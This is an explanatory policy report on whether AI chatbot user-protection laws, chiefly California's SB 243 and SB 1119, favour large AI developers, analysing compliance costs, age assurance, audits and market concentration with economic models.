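# Do user-protection laws for AI chat products entrench the largest AI developers?

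## What the chat laws require and who must comply

User-protection laws for AI chat products mostly date from 2025 and 2026. They typically require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, respond when a user mentions suicide, and take extra care with minors. Twelve US states had passed such laws by September 2026, and the European Union has its own disclosure rule. California also requires independent audits. Its newest law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

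The California Senate passed an early version of that law 39 to 0, so the dispute is over who can afford to comply rather than over the law's aims. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), records an objection from the American Innovators Network, a startup lobby group, that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. If the objection is sound, laws that respond to the failings of the biggest chat products could protect the companies that make them from smaller competitors.

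### Developers and operators

A developer trains AI models. An operator offers a chat product, meaning a service in which a person converses with an AI model. Some companies do both. OpenAI trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT, and Google and Anthropic do the same with Gemini and Claude. Other operators rent models from developers, usually paying by the amount of text processed. Perplexity, a search assistant, sends its users' queries to other companies' models, and Microsoft's Copilot uses both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).

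Chat products also differ in what people use them for. General assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and do work. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a persistent character to talk to for company, friendship or romance. The two categories overlap. For example, Everything-PR's *AI Girlfriend Marketing* (2026) puts the companion characters of Grok, xAI's assistant, in the same category as Replika.

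The chat laws place their duties on operators. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the first of California's two laws, defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. A two-person startup that builds a character on a rented model must therefore comply, and the model's developer has no duties under that law for the startup's product. A company like OpenAI must comply for ChatGPT, but it also collects fees from smaller operators that must comply. When one of those operators closes, the developer loses a customer and may gain some of the operator's users.

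### How large the largest are

The marketing agency Momentic compiles monthly traffic shares for the seven largest general assistants from estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb. Those assistants drew a combined 10.68 billion web visits in October 2026. Counts of active users give a different picture. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT had lost its majority, and *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude*, from the Russian news site Monavista Daily (2026), gave the underlying numbers from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower.

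| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits worldwide, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Web visits in the US, October 2026 | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% | Momentic |
| Active users, June 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Monavista Daily |

ChatGPT always kept a majority of web visits, with a low of 53.7% in May. The gap between the companies changes even more when measured by paying subscribers. Moore (2026), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a ranking from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that in August ChatGPT had 14 times as many monthly phone users as Claude but only about three times as many paying subscribers in the United States. Claude had also passed Gemini among those subscribers. So Claude is small on phones but one of ChatGPT's two nearest rivals among Americans who pay. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly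 ChatGPT users in September, and Alphabet's chief executive put the Gemini app at 1 billion users in October, as Xinhua reported in *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), but the two companies count users differently.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms. The index runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones, so ChatGPT's 56.6% share adds about 3,200 points while Perplexity's 0.8% adds less than one. Based on Momentic's worldwide web shares, the HHI of the seven assistants is roughly 3,970. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

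A year earlier the same calculation gives about 5,580, so by this index the market has become much less concentrated. But almost all of the share ChatGPT lost went to Google and Anthropic. Over that year, the combined share of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rose from 89.4% to 93.0%, while that of the other four assistants fell from 10.5% to 6.9%. Whether the laws favour "the largest developers" may therefore depend on whether that means the leader or the leading group, because their shares moved in opposite directions in 2026. The figures leave out Meta AI, the companion apps and the big Chinese-language assistants, and including them would probably lower the index.

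There is much less data on companion apps. *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a Chinese market review, estimated that the companion app Talkie had more than 30 million monthly users in July 2026. It also described a newcomer, Dootchi, that reached four million downloads within three months of launch by offering free, ad-supported role-play with few restrictions. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 1119 cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide and said the number of operators in California is unknown. Moore's ranking now excludes products designed mainly for sexual content, including some companion services. Small operators are easiest to find in this part of the market, but nobody measures it well, so many could close without the closures showing up in any published market share.

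Newcomers were already becoming rarer among the popular products. Only eleven products first appeared in Moore's October list, the fewest in its seven editions, when nine of the twelve state laws had not yet taken effect. The slowdown was mostly due to something other than the chat laws.

### California's two laws

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "companion chatbot", which it defines as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a general assistant can fall under the law even if its maker never sold it as a companion. The law excludes only three kinds of product: bots used solely for tasks such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers.

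Under SB 243, an operator must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It may not let the chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol to prevent suicide or self-harm content and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis line. It must publish the protocol and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees. The law has no size threshold based on revenue, users or computing power, so a student with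 a hobby app has the same duties as OpenAI.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes in its legislative database, goes well beyond SB 243, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Every operator must either determine whether a user is a child or give all its users the protections the law reserves for children. Operators that determine age start with the age signal that operating systems and app stores supply under another California statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act. Age assurance is the general term for methods of checking or estimating whether a user is a minor.

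What comes next depends on whether the operator admits children. One that shuts them out has little left to do beyond publishing a description of how it complies with the age rules. One that lets them in takes on the full list:

- Before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess the risks to children in writing and take documented steps to reduce them.
- It must switch off the chatbot's long-term memory and push notifications by default for children, with some latitude on memory for those aged 16 and 17. It must also limit them to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings.
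- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging emotional reliance or flattering to excess.
- It may not sell a child's data or aim advertising at a child using what the child said in a chat.
- It must commission an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and another every two years.

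The third item describes much of what a companion app sells. A small companion operator will probably find it simpler to exclude minors than to build a separate product for them, and the law allows it to do so. That weakens the claim that SB 1119 imposes heavy costs on every small operator, though an operator that excludes minors loses those users.

Under the enacted crisis rule, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat must either notify the parent, where the accounts are linked, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. News accounts made the rule sound stricter. Lecher, for example, wrote that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The Assembly committee's analysis of the bill's June draft lists yearly audits, punitive damages and notice to parents within 12 hours, none of which is in the final version.

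Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audit duty until 2032. The enacted text contains two alternative audit sections, both with this exemption. Which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a companion bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405 in the same week, so the section that leaves auditors' qualifications to that bill should apply.

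Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over breaches of the main child-protection duties, but they are not guaranteed the $1,000 minimum that SB 243 provides. SB 1119 also removes SB 243's duties toward known minors. If the removal takes effect on 1 January 2027, as California statutes ordinarily do, the three-hour reminders will end six months before the new protections start.

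### Other states, the European Union and Congress

Besides California, eleven states have chat laws. Those in New York and Hawaii are already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared the twelve states' laws in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, shortly before Newsom signed SB 1119. All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI system and to have a protocol that detects expressions of suicidal thoughts and refers the user to help. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add duties toward minors, such as blocking sexual content and discouraging emotional dependence.

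Beyond that core the laws differ, and some of the differences directly affect cost. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, a broader scope than California's. In most states the duties toward minors apply only where the operator knows or has reason to know a user's age, but Colorado requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate it, and Georgia requires the same of services that may produce sexual content. Oregon requires operators to draw on clinical expertise when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a first referral. Connecticut, the strictest, forbids offering a companion bot to minors if the operator could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A small operator can install a notice or a filter, but will find it harder to show that a general-purpose model, which it may not have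 trained, is incapable of a given kind of conversation.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The duty falls on the "provider", which includes a company that has a system built and markets it under its own name, so an operator that rents its model can be liable. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Article 50 requires far less than the state laws, with no suicide protocol and no time limits for children.

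Members of the US Congress have proposed national rules. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make operators verify users' ages. Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act, from September 2025, would require parental consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot. A national standard could spare small operators the work of reading a dozen statutes, but only if it replaced the state laws.

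### Entrenchment, cost and safety

An incumbent is a firm that already holds a large share of the market when a rule takes effect. A rule entrenches an incumbent if it makes a challenge from rivals or newcomers more difficult, more expensive or less likely. Entrenchment is different from concentration, because a firm can hold 60% of a market when people like its product and still lose that share within a year when a better one appears.

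Compliance costs are the usual explanation for how such laws might entrench large developers. Fixed costs favor large firms because they are spread over more users. If a written risk assessment costs $50,000, an operator with 10,000 users spends $5 per user on it, and one with 100 million users spends a twentieth of a cent. SB 1119 adds slightly to that advantage by letting one assessment or audit cover a set of comparable chatbots. A fee for each age check costs both operators about the same per user, unless the larger one negotiates a discount. Where penalties are charged per affected child, the total grows with the number of children a service reaches.

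Arguments about the chat laws often switch between two senses of "safety". User safety means protecting the people who use a chat product, such as a teenager in crisis. Large-scale safety means protecting society from severe harm by powerful AI, such as help with a biological weapon. A market with fewer companies could improve one and damage the other. Three big operators might run better crisis protocols than a hundred small ones while their developers race to release more dangerous models, or the reverse might happen.

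The argument that these laws entrench large developers depends on three claims: the duties cost operators money, the cost falls more heavily on small operators than on large ones, and some small operators leave the market or never enter it as a result. Whether the smaller market is more or less safe is a separate question, and a person can accept all three claims and still welcome the result. No study appears to have measured the market effect of the chat laws, most of which have not yet taken effect. The nearest evidence comes from older rules on other products, chiefly the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, and COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy.

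## What each duty costs an operator

The best evidence on cost comes from SB 976, California's 2024 statute on algorithmic social media feeds, which requires companies to determine which users are minors. SB 1119 applies the same standard to chat users whose age an operator cannot learn from their device. California's Department of Justice commissioned a cost estimate for its SB 976 regulations, Evergreen Economics' *Economic Impact Analysis of Proposed Regulations* (2026). Evergreen estimated a first-year cost of $5.73 million for an assumed 200 operators, or about $28,700 each. It called the impact minimal because the regulations would add less than 0.5% to what those companies already spend on compliance.

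That percentage fits large firms better than small ones. The existing spending comes to $1.2 billion a year, an average of $6 million per operator, which is far more than a startup spends. Evergreen assumed that compliance costs a company 1.34% of its wage bill. At that rate, a startup with $400,000 in wages spends about $5,400 a year, and the two documents that the regulations require of every operator would cost it another $5,500. Evergreen suspected that small operators would bear relatively greater costs but gave no separate figure for them.

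### Notices and reports

A notice that the user is talking to a machine is one line of on-screen text, so an operator pays for it once. The closest equivalent with a cost estimate is the set of notices that SB 976 requires operators to send to minors and their parents. Evergreen puts the total for legal, technical and translation work at about $7,150 per operator. A chat disclosure should cost less, since it has one audience and asks for no consent. At that price, separate versions for twelve states would cost about $86,000, but an operator could write one notice to the strictest standard and show it everywhere.

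Reporting is also a fixed cost. Operators must report the number of crisis referrals they make to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, and those that admit children must publish a child safety policy. Evergreen priced a published account of how an operator checks ages at $1,610, and a written protocol for dealing with users who try to evade the check at $3,880. These documents don't need to be longer for an operator with 100 million users than for one with 10,000.

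### Detecting self-harm

To meet the crisis duties, an operator needs software that recognises suicidal statements, a response that points the user to a crisis line, and a published protocol. The operator writes the response and the protocol once, but the cost of detection grows with use because the software has to process every message.

Free tools can do much of that reading. Since 2022, OpenAI has offered its API customers a free moderation service that scores text for several kinds of self-harm content. Meta publishes Llama Guard, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) with a category for suicide and self-harm. An operator that runs Llama Guard itself still pays for the computing.

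SB 1119's duty to notify a parent or connect a child to a crisis line depends on judging how serious a statement is, which a classifier cannot do alone. A tool that scores single messages may miss a threat that builds over a long conversation, or flag a song lyric. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, an app with 10,000 weekly users would see about 15 such people a week, and one with a million would see 1,500. The cost of human review therefore grows mostly with the number of users, but even the smallest operator needs someone available to do it. Oregon's requirement to draw on clinical expertise adds a cost that a small operator cannot spread over many users.

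The wording of the California rule limits the expense. The duty to notify or connect begins only when the operator itself makes the determination, and the statute sets no accuracy standard for detection. An operator with a crude detector would rarely make that determination and would save money on review, but it would be more exposed to a lawsuit if a child came to harm. An operator that knows a death or serious self-harm is linked to its chatbot must also notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

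### Checking ages

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup. Operating systems and app stores must then send apps a signal that places the user in one of four groups: children under 13, those aged 13–15, those aged 16–17, and adults. An app must request this signal when a user downloads and launches it. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operator that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range. For app users, the operator's main task is to attach the signal to the right account, which costs almost nothing per user.

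People who use a chat product only in a browser may send no AB 1043 signal. For them, the operator must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The attorney general's proposed regulations would let operators do this with facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic proofs of age, but not with a user's own declaration. Yet the AB 1043 signal is itself based on an age that the device's account holder declares, so a declared age counts when it comes through a phone's settings but not when a user types it into a website.

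Evergreen took its prices for these checks from New York's estimate for a similar social media law. Under New York's method, every user gets a face scan. If the scan is inconclusive, the user shows a document, and users who dispute the result can appeal. Evergreen's totals imply that about 18% of users need the document check and about 1% appeal. The bottom row of the table applies those rates to the highest and lowest prices.

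| Cost | Highest price | Evergreen's average | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face scan | $0.15 | $0.08 | $0.05 |
| Document check | $0.15 | $0.09 | $0.08 |
| Appeal | $6.25 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Combined cost per account | $0.24 | $0.16 | $0.13 |

The smallest operators pay the highest unit prices because vendors discount large volumes. An operator with 10,000 Californian accounts would pay about $2,400, nearly twice the per-account price for the largest platforms. Evergreen's average web-only operator, with about 518,000 accounts, would pay $82,707 in the first year, 40% of it for appeals. Utah's regulators gave a wider range for their own social media rule, $0.05 to $0.45 per completed check.

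The signal would remove most of this cost. Evergreen assumed that it would conflict with other information about the user in 18% of cases, and that only those users would need a check. That lowers the average from 16 cents per account to about 3 cents. But Evergreen took the 18% from the error rate of face scans, so it is a guess about how often declared ages will be doubtful.

Chat products may benefit less from AB 1043 than social networks do. Evergreen assumed that only two of its 200 operators lacked a mobile app, whereas general assistants draw billions of web visits a month. App stores also restrict sexual content, which keeps some adult companion services on the web, so AB 1043 offers them little relief. By these proxies, an adults-only web service with 10,000 Californian accounts would still spend only about $8,000 in its first year on checks and the two documents.

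Rules in other states could change that sum. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's draft regulations would accept largely the same age-check methods as California's, so one system could serve both states. New York's final rules for social media, which the law firm ZwillGen expects to influence other states, take effect on 25 January 2027. They require annual accuracy tests and at least ten years of record-keeping. The trade association NetChoice, which opposes the rules, argues that these requirements burden smaller services most. Its point about costs is sound, since a yearly test is a fixed cost. If states applied the same requirement to chat products, age assurance would no longer be mainly a per-user cost.

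### Treating every user as a child

SB 1119 lets an operator skip age checks if it gives every user the protections meant for children. That saves the cost of scans and appeals but changes the product for adults, who also get the limits on memory, notifications and time. The operator may loosen these limits only for someone it actually knows is not a child. The measures against romantic talk and emotional reliance cover everyone.

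A homework helper could accept these limits with little loss. A companion app for adults would lose most of what it sells, and a general assistant could not serve people who use it throughout the working day. The option therefore helps small operators whose products already suit children.

Treating every user as a child may also save an operator more than the price of age checks. The definitions in the enacted text, reproduced in *SB 1119* (2026) by the legislative tracking service GovBuddy, apply most duties only to an operator "who allows child users once age has been determined". An operator that treats everyone as a child never determines anyone's age. The clause that creates this option lists the child protections and the data rules but not risk assessments or audits, so on a literal reading such an operator would escape both. A court could instead find that it plainly allows children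 and owes the full set of duties. Until a court rules, a startup that relies on the literal reading takes a legal risk.

### Parental controls and time limits

An operator that admits children must build accounts that parents can link to a child's and use to change the default settings and block a child under 16. It must also promote these controls to parents. The two-hour daily limit covers all the chatbots an operator controls, so a company with several apps must track use across all of them. By January 2028, and every two years after that, the operator must test its interface with representative samples of children and parents. The June draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have required those tests every year.

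Nearly all of the cost Evergreen estimates is fixed. Its proxy covers only the parental consent process. Evergreen cites New York's estimate of $4,008 for a platform that already complies with COPPA, mostly for drafting a notice to minors. A startup without a consent system would pay more. Checking parents' identities is a per-user cost, but Evergreen assumed that a parent would start the process for only one minor in twelve, which puts the cost of the checks at $89,522 for all 200 operators combined. Evergreen could not estimate what default time limits would cost to run.

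Time limits also reduce use, and the lost revenue may exceed every compliance bill. Evergreen estimated that a Californian minor spends 795 hours a year on algorithmic feeds. SB 976's default limit of one hour a day would cut that to 365 hours if no parent changed it. Evergreen's estimate of $1,467 a year in advertising revenue per minor is probably too high, because multiplying it by Evergreen's count of 5.9 million minors gives $8.7 billion, which Evergreen also presents as the six largest platforms' entire advertising revenue in the state. But even a tenth of $1,467 is several hundred times the cost of an age check. Chat products earn much of their money from subscriptions and have a two-hour limit, so their losses would differ. The loss grows with the number of minors who use a product, so it does not by itself favour large operators. Companion apps whose young users talk for hours would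 lose the most.

### Risk assessments

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot to children, an operator must assess four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, psychological harm, privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination. The written assessment must summarise any test results, describe the methods, cite the public benchmarks used and name any experts consulted. A small company can therefore use free tests, but if it relies only on public benchmarks, it needs someone who can justify that choice in writing.

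The assessment is a recurring fixed cost. The enacted text ties it to releases, so a company that releases more often pays more often. GovBuddy's summary describes it as annual, which reflects an earlier draft. Evergreen's prices of $1,610 and $3,880 are for documents that describe systems an operator already has. An assessment that reports tests of a chatbot will cost more, so those prices are best read as a lower bound.

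Two provisions reduce the cost of assessments. One assessment may cover comparable chatbots, which helps companies with many similar characters or versions. An operator may also reuse an assessment it prepared under another law if the scope and effect are similar. Reuse will matter more as other states add their own assessment requirements, and it most helps operators that already have compliance staff.

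### Audits before launch

SB 1119 requires an operator to have its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if it launches later, and to repeat the audit every two years. It also requires an extra audit before an operator releases a substantial modification that its own risk assessment shows to be riskier for children. Taken alone, this schedule would put newcomers at a disadvantage, because a company that launched in 2027 could pay for its first audit out of revenue, while one that launched in 2030 would need an audit before it had any customers.

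The exemption for operators with less than $500 million in revenue delays that result until 2032. A new company has no revenue, so it qualifies, and from 2029 to 2031 the launch rule applies only to companies that are already large, such as a big retailer releasing its first companion chatbot.

The exemption ends on 1 January 2032, and from then on a startup that wants to admit children must pay for an audit before launch. Auditors charge mainly for the controls and documents they review, so a startup with few users cannot expect a proportionally low fee. If an audit cost $100,000, a startup with $500,000 in funding would spend a fifth of that money before earning anything. The startup could avoid the audit by excluding children, and perhaps by treating all users as children.

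The law does not spell out a transition for small operators already on the market, such as a company that launched in 2030 under the exemption. By 2032 the deadline that would have applied to that company has passed, so its safest course is to complete an audit before the exemption ends.

The audit is due before an operator "first makes a companion chatbot publicly available", which could mean the operator's first chatbot or the first release of each chatbot. Under the first reading, an established company could launch a second product without auditing it beforehand, while a newcomer in 2032 would need an audit before launching. That would favour incumbents more clearly than anything else in the law. Under the second reading, both would face the same rule, though an established company could use one audit for a group of comparable products.

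The supply of auditors will also affect the price. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the companion law, which requires the state to open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling covered audits from that date. Large operators' first audits are due the same day. If few auditors register, those that do can charge more in the following years. Auditors will also pay an annual fee and will probably pass part of it on to clients. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) recorded an agency estimate that an earlier version of the programme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover the full cost and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The enacted version dropped some of the agency's record-keeping duties, so it may cost less.

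### Penalties and lawsuits

SB 1119 sets civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation. A startup with 500 young Californian users could therefore owe up to $2.5 million for one violation that affected all of them, and an operator with a million such users could owe up to $5 billion. A court can set a lower sum. The startup's $2.5 million might exceed everything it owns, while a large company could survive a penalty well below the maximum. The prosecutor's office that brings a case generally keeps the penalty, which gives local prosecutors a reason to sue.

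Under SB 1119, families of harmed children can sue over the crisis protocol, default settings, notices and prohibited chatbot behaviour, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. Any financial harm they allege must exceed $1,000, and any emotional harm must amount to serious distress. SB 243's minimum damages of $1,000 per violation still apply to its AI disclosure and suicide protocol rules, which cover users of all ages.

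Damages depend on how many people were hurt, but much of the cost of a defence is the same for a company with 5,000 users as for one with 5 million, because both must pay lawyers to answer a complaint, hand over records and argue motions. A large operator has more users who might sue, but it can also spread the cost of its legal staff over more cases. Settling a weak claim may cost a small operator less than defending it successfully.

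### Renting the safeguards

Much of this protection comes with the model an operator rents. Large developers train their models to refuse requests for help with self-harm and to suggest crisis lines. A startup that rents one of these models benefits from years of safety work without hiring a safety team. Renting also turns part of a fixed cost into one that rises with use, an arrangement small operators need.

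Legal responsibility stays with the operator under SB 1119, as it does under SB 243. If a rented model encourages a child to hurt themselves, prosecutors can seek penalties from the operator, which can recover money from the developer only if its contract with the developer allows it. An auditor must also have access to all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, and some of it, such as the developer's safety tests, may be outside the operator's control.

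Rented models also change on the developer's schedule. Under the statute, any update that materially changes a chatbot's functionality or performance is a substantial modification. When a developer retires a model and the operator switches to the replacement, the operator may have to do a new risk assessment for a change it did not choose. A developer that runs its own chat product has the same duty, but it chooses the date and already has the test results.

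The developer may also be a competitor. OpenAI sells access to its models to operators whose products compete with ChatGPT, and it can change its prices or terms. Operators can limit this dependence by switching between developers or running an open-weight model, but switching may require another assessment, and running an open-weight model means taking over the safety work that was included in the price of model access. The more safeguards the law requires, the more valuable it becomes to buy model access and safety work together, so the duties could strengthen large developers even if no small operator closes.

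*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models how a general-purpose developer and the specialists who adapt its technology bargain over sharing revenue. In the model, a specialist contributes to improving the product, free-rides on the developer's investment, or abstains. A duty that raises a small operator's costs could lead it to free-ride or abstain instead of contributing.

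The same three researchers added a regulator to their model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In that model, a weak safety standard imposed only on specialists can make the final product less safe than having no standard. Suitable standards on both developers and specialists can improve safety and performance and leave both groups better off. The chat laws resemble the first case because they regulate operators but not developers that only supply models. However, the result depends on the standard being weak, and it concerns safety rather than market share. The comparison also fits less well for companies like OpenAI, which are both developers and operators and are bound by the chat laws as operators.

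## How compliance costs can favour large firms

Per-user costs also affect how much a fixed compliance cost favours large operators, because they reduce the margin an operator has for paying the fixed cost.

### The break-even point

Let m be the yearly margin an operator earns on each user, meaning what the user brings in minus what the user costs to serve. A new law adds a fixed compliance cost of F a year and a per-user compliance cost of v. An operator with N users then has N × (m − v) − F left over. It breaks even when that sum is zero:

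N = F / (m − v)

With invented figures of $500,000 for F, $12 for m and $2 for v, an operator keeps $10 per user and needs 50,000 users to cover the fixed cost. An operator with 100 million users pays the same $500,000, or half a cent per user.

Raising the per-user cost, v, to $7 would double the break-even point to 100,000 users, even with the same fixed cost. A thin margin also raises the break-even point, so at the original v, a free app that earns $3 a year per user from advertising would need 500,000 users. If the law imposed only a per-user cost, size would not matter, and any operator whose margin exceeded that cost could pay it.

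Operators also have to cover salaries and other overheads. If these come to $1 million, the operator in the example needs about 83,000 users to break even before the law and 150,000 after it. A new company starts with no users, so the law lengthens the period of losses that its investors have to fund.

Real fixed costs may be far below $500,000. With a $12 margin per user, an adults-only service that spent $5,500 on the documents Evergreen Economics priced and 24 cents on each age check would break even with fewer than 500 users. If it admitted children and paid $100,000 for an audit every two years, it would need about 4,700 users, not counting the cost of risk assessments and parental controls. A startup with a few thousand paying customers could probably survive either bill. Hobby projects and free apps are more vulnerable because they have hardly any margin.

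### From closures to concentration

Suppose a market has four million users. Three large firms hold 50%, 25% and 15% of them, and ten small firms hold 1% each, or 40,000 users. The HHI is 50² + 25² + 15² + 10 × 1² = 3,360. All ten small firms are below the 50,000-user break-even point, so they close. If their users move to the three survivors in proportion to size, the HHI rises to about 4,136. For comparison, the US merger guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points in a market this concentrated.

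The table shows each firm's change in yearly profit under two versions of the law. The first imposes only the $500,000 fixed cost, and the second adds the $2 per-user cost. The fixed cost alone still closes the small firms, because a firm then needs about 41,700 users to break even.

| Firm | Share before | Share after | Profit change, fixed cost only | Profit change, fixed and per-user cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
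| Leader | 50% | 55.6% | +$2.2 million | −$2.3 million |
| Second | 25% | 27.8% | +$0.8 million | −$1.4 million |
| Third | 15% | 16.7% | +$0.3 million | −$1.0 million |
| Each small firm | 1% | 0 | −$0.5 million | −$0.5 million |

Concentration rises equally in both versions, but the leader profits only from the law with no per-user cost. A law can therefore entrench the largest firms while reducing their profits. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger formally model the same two effects. Compliance costs reduce every firm's profit, but when the least profitable firms close, the survivors gain customers. They conclude that large firms can benefit from rules that raise fixed costs, while firms of every size will resist rules that raise only per-unit costs.

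The HHI also depends on where the users go. If everyone from the ten small firms chose the leader, it would reach 4,450, and if they all chose the third firm, it would be only 3,750. It depends even more on how many users the closing firms had. If small chat operators together held 1% of users and all of them closed, the index would rise by only about 2%. Dozens of companion apps could close with almost no effect on the HHI, but competition would still suffer because none of them could grow into a serious rival.

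### Raising rivals' costs

A dominant firm can profit from something that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs by enough. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, developed this idea as an alternative to predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors and profits only later, if at all. A rival whose costs rise cuts its output immediately, so the dominant firm can raise its price or take more of the market even if the rival stays in business.

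Salop and Scheffman's examples of raising rivals' costs include exclusive contracts with retailers, industry-wide wage agreements that hit labour-intensive small firms hardest, and product standards. They wrote that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator". They were describing deliberate conduct, but higher costs affect competition in the same way when a legislature imposes them to protect children.

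In their model, one dominant firm faces a fringe of small firms, each of which keeps expanding until serving one more customer would cost more than the market price. When a rule raises the cost of serving a customer, the small firms supply less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Solving the model for a dominant firm that keeps its sales constant gives:

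price rise = increase in rivals' marginal cost × sR / (sR + d)

Here R is the rivals' combined market share. The supply elasticity s is the percentage by which rivals increase output when the price rises by 1%, and the demand elasticity d is the percentage by which customers reduce their purchases. If R is one half, s is 2 and d is 1, the price rises by half of the rivals' extra cost, so the dominant firm profits only if its own average cost rises by less than half as much as theirs.

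Age checks come close to that line. At the vendor prices Evergreen Economics used, the largest platforms pay about 54% as much per account as the smallest operators. With these invented elasticities, a leader would lose slightly from an age-check rule. If its rivals held only 10% of the market, the price would rise by a sixth of their extra cost, and the leader would lose more. A firm that already has most of the market gains little when its rivals' costs rise, because they are too small to affect the price much.

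Unlike variable costs, fixed costs do not change the cost of serving one more customer, so they do not affect a small firm's output unless they cause it to close or stay out of the market. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that earlier theory had concentrated on variable costs. The distinction matters for the chat laws because many of the duties consist of writing, testing and auditing.

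The price part of the model fits chat products poorly because most people use them for free. If its small rivals struggled, a leading firm would be more likely to gain users, data and future subscribers than to raise its price.

### Why consent rules favour broad services

A privacy rule can also help large firms when complying costs them nothing. *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011; journal version 2015) models a generalist firm that meets all of a consumer's needs fairly well and a specialist that meets a few of them better. Each firm earns more per user if it can use customer data. The privacy rule requires it to ask for consent first, and giving consent takes the user some time and effort.

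The rule can keep the specialist out of the market. Suppose, hypothetically, that the generalist's service is worth $6 to a user. The specialist covers a fifth of the user's needs, at a quality that would be worth $10 if it covered them all, so adding it is worth a fifth of the $4 difference, or 80 cents. The specialist earns $2 per user with data and $1.20 without. Entering the market costs it $1.50 per user, so it makes a profit only with data.

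Without the rule, the specialist enters and makes 50 cents. With the rule, a user who values the trouble of consenting at $1 will not consent for a gain of 80 cents, so the specialist would have to operate without data. It would then lose 30 cents per user, so it stays out. The user still consents to the generalist because it covers needs that no other firm meets.

Age checks are a similar nuisance. One face scan for ChatGPT covers homework, travel plans and late-night conversation, while a companion app requires another scan for a single use. SB 1119 lets an operator treat everyone as a child instead, which resembles operating without data because users avoid the check but adults get a less valuable product.

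Campbell and colleagues suggest two remedies: standard consent forms that are easy to understand, and a single consent that applies to all firms. California's age signal resembles the single consent, so it should remove much of this disadvantage for small apps, though not for browser-only services.

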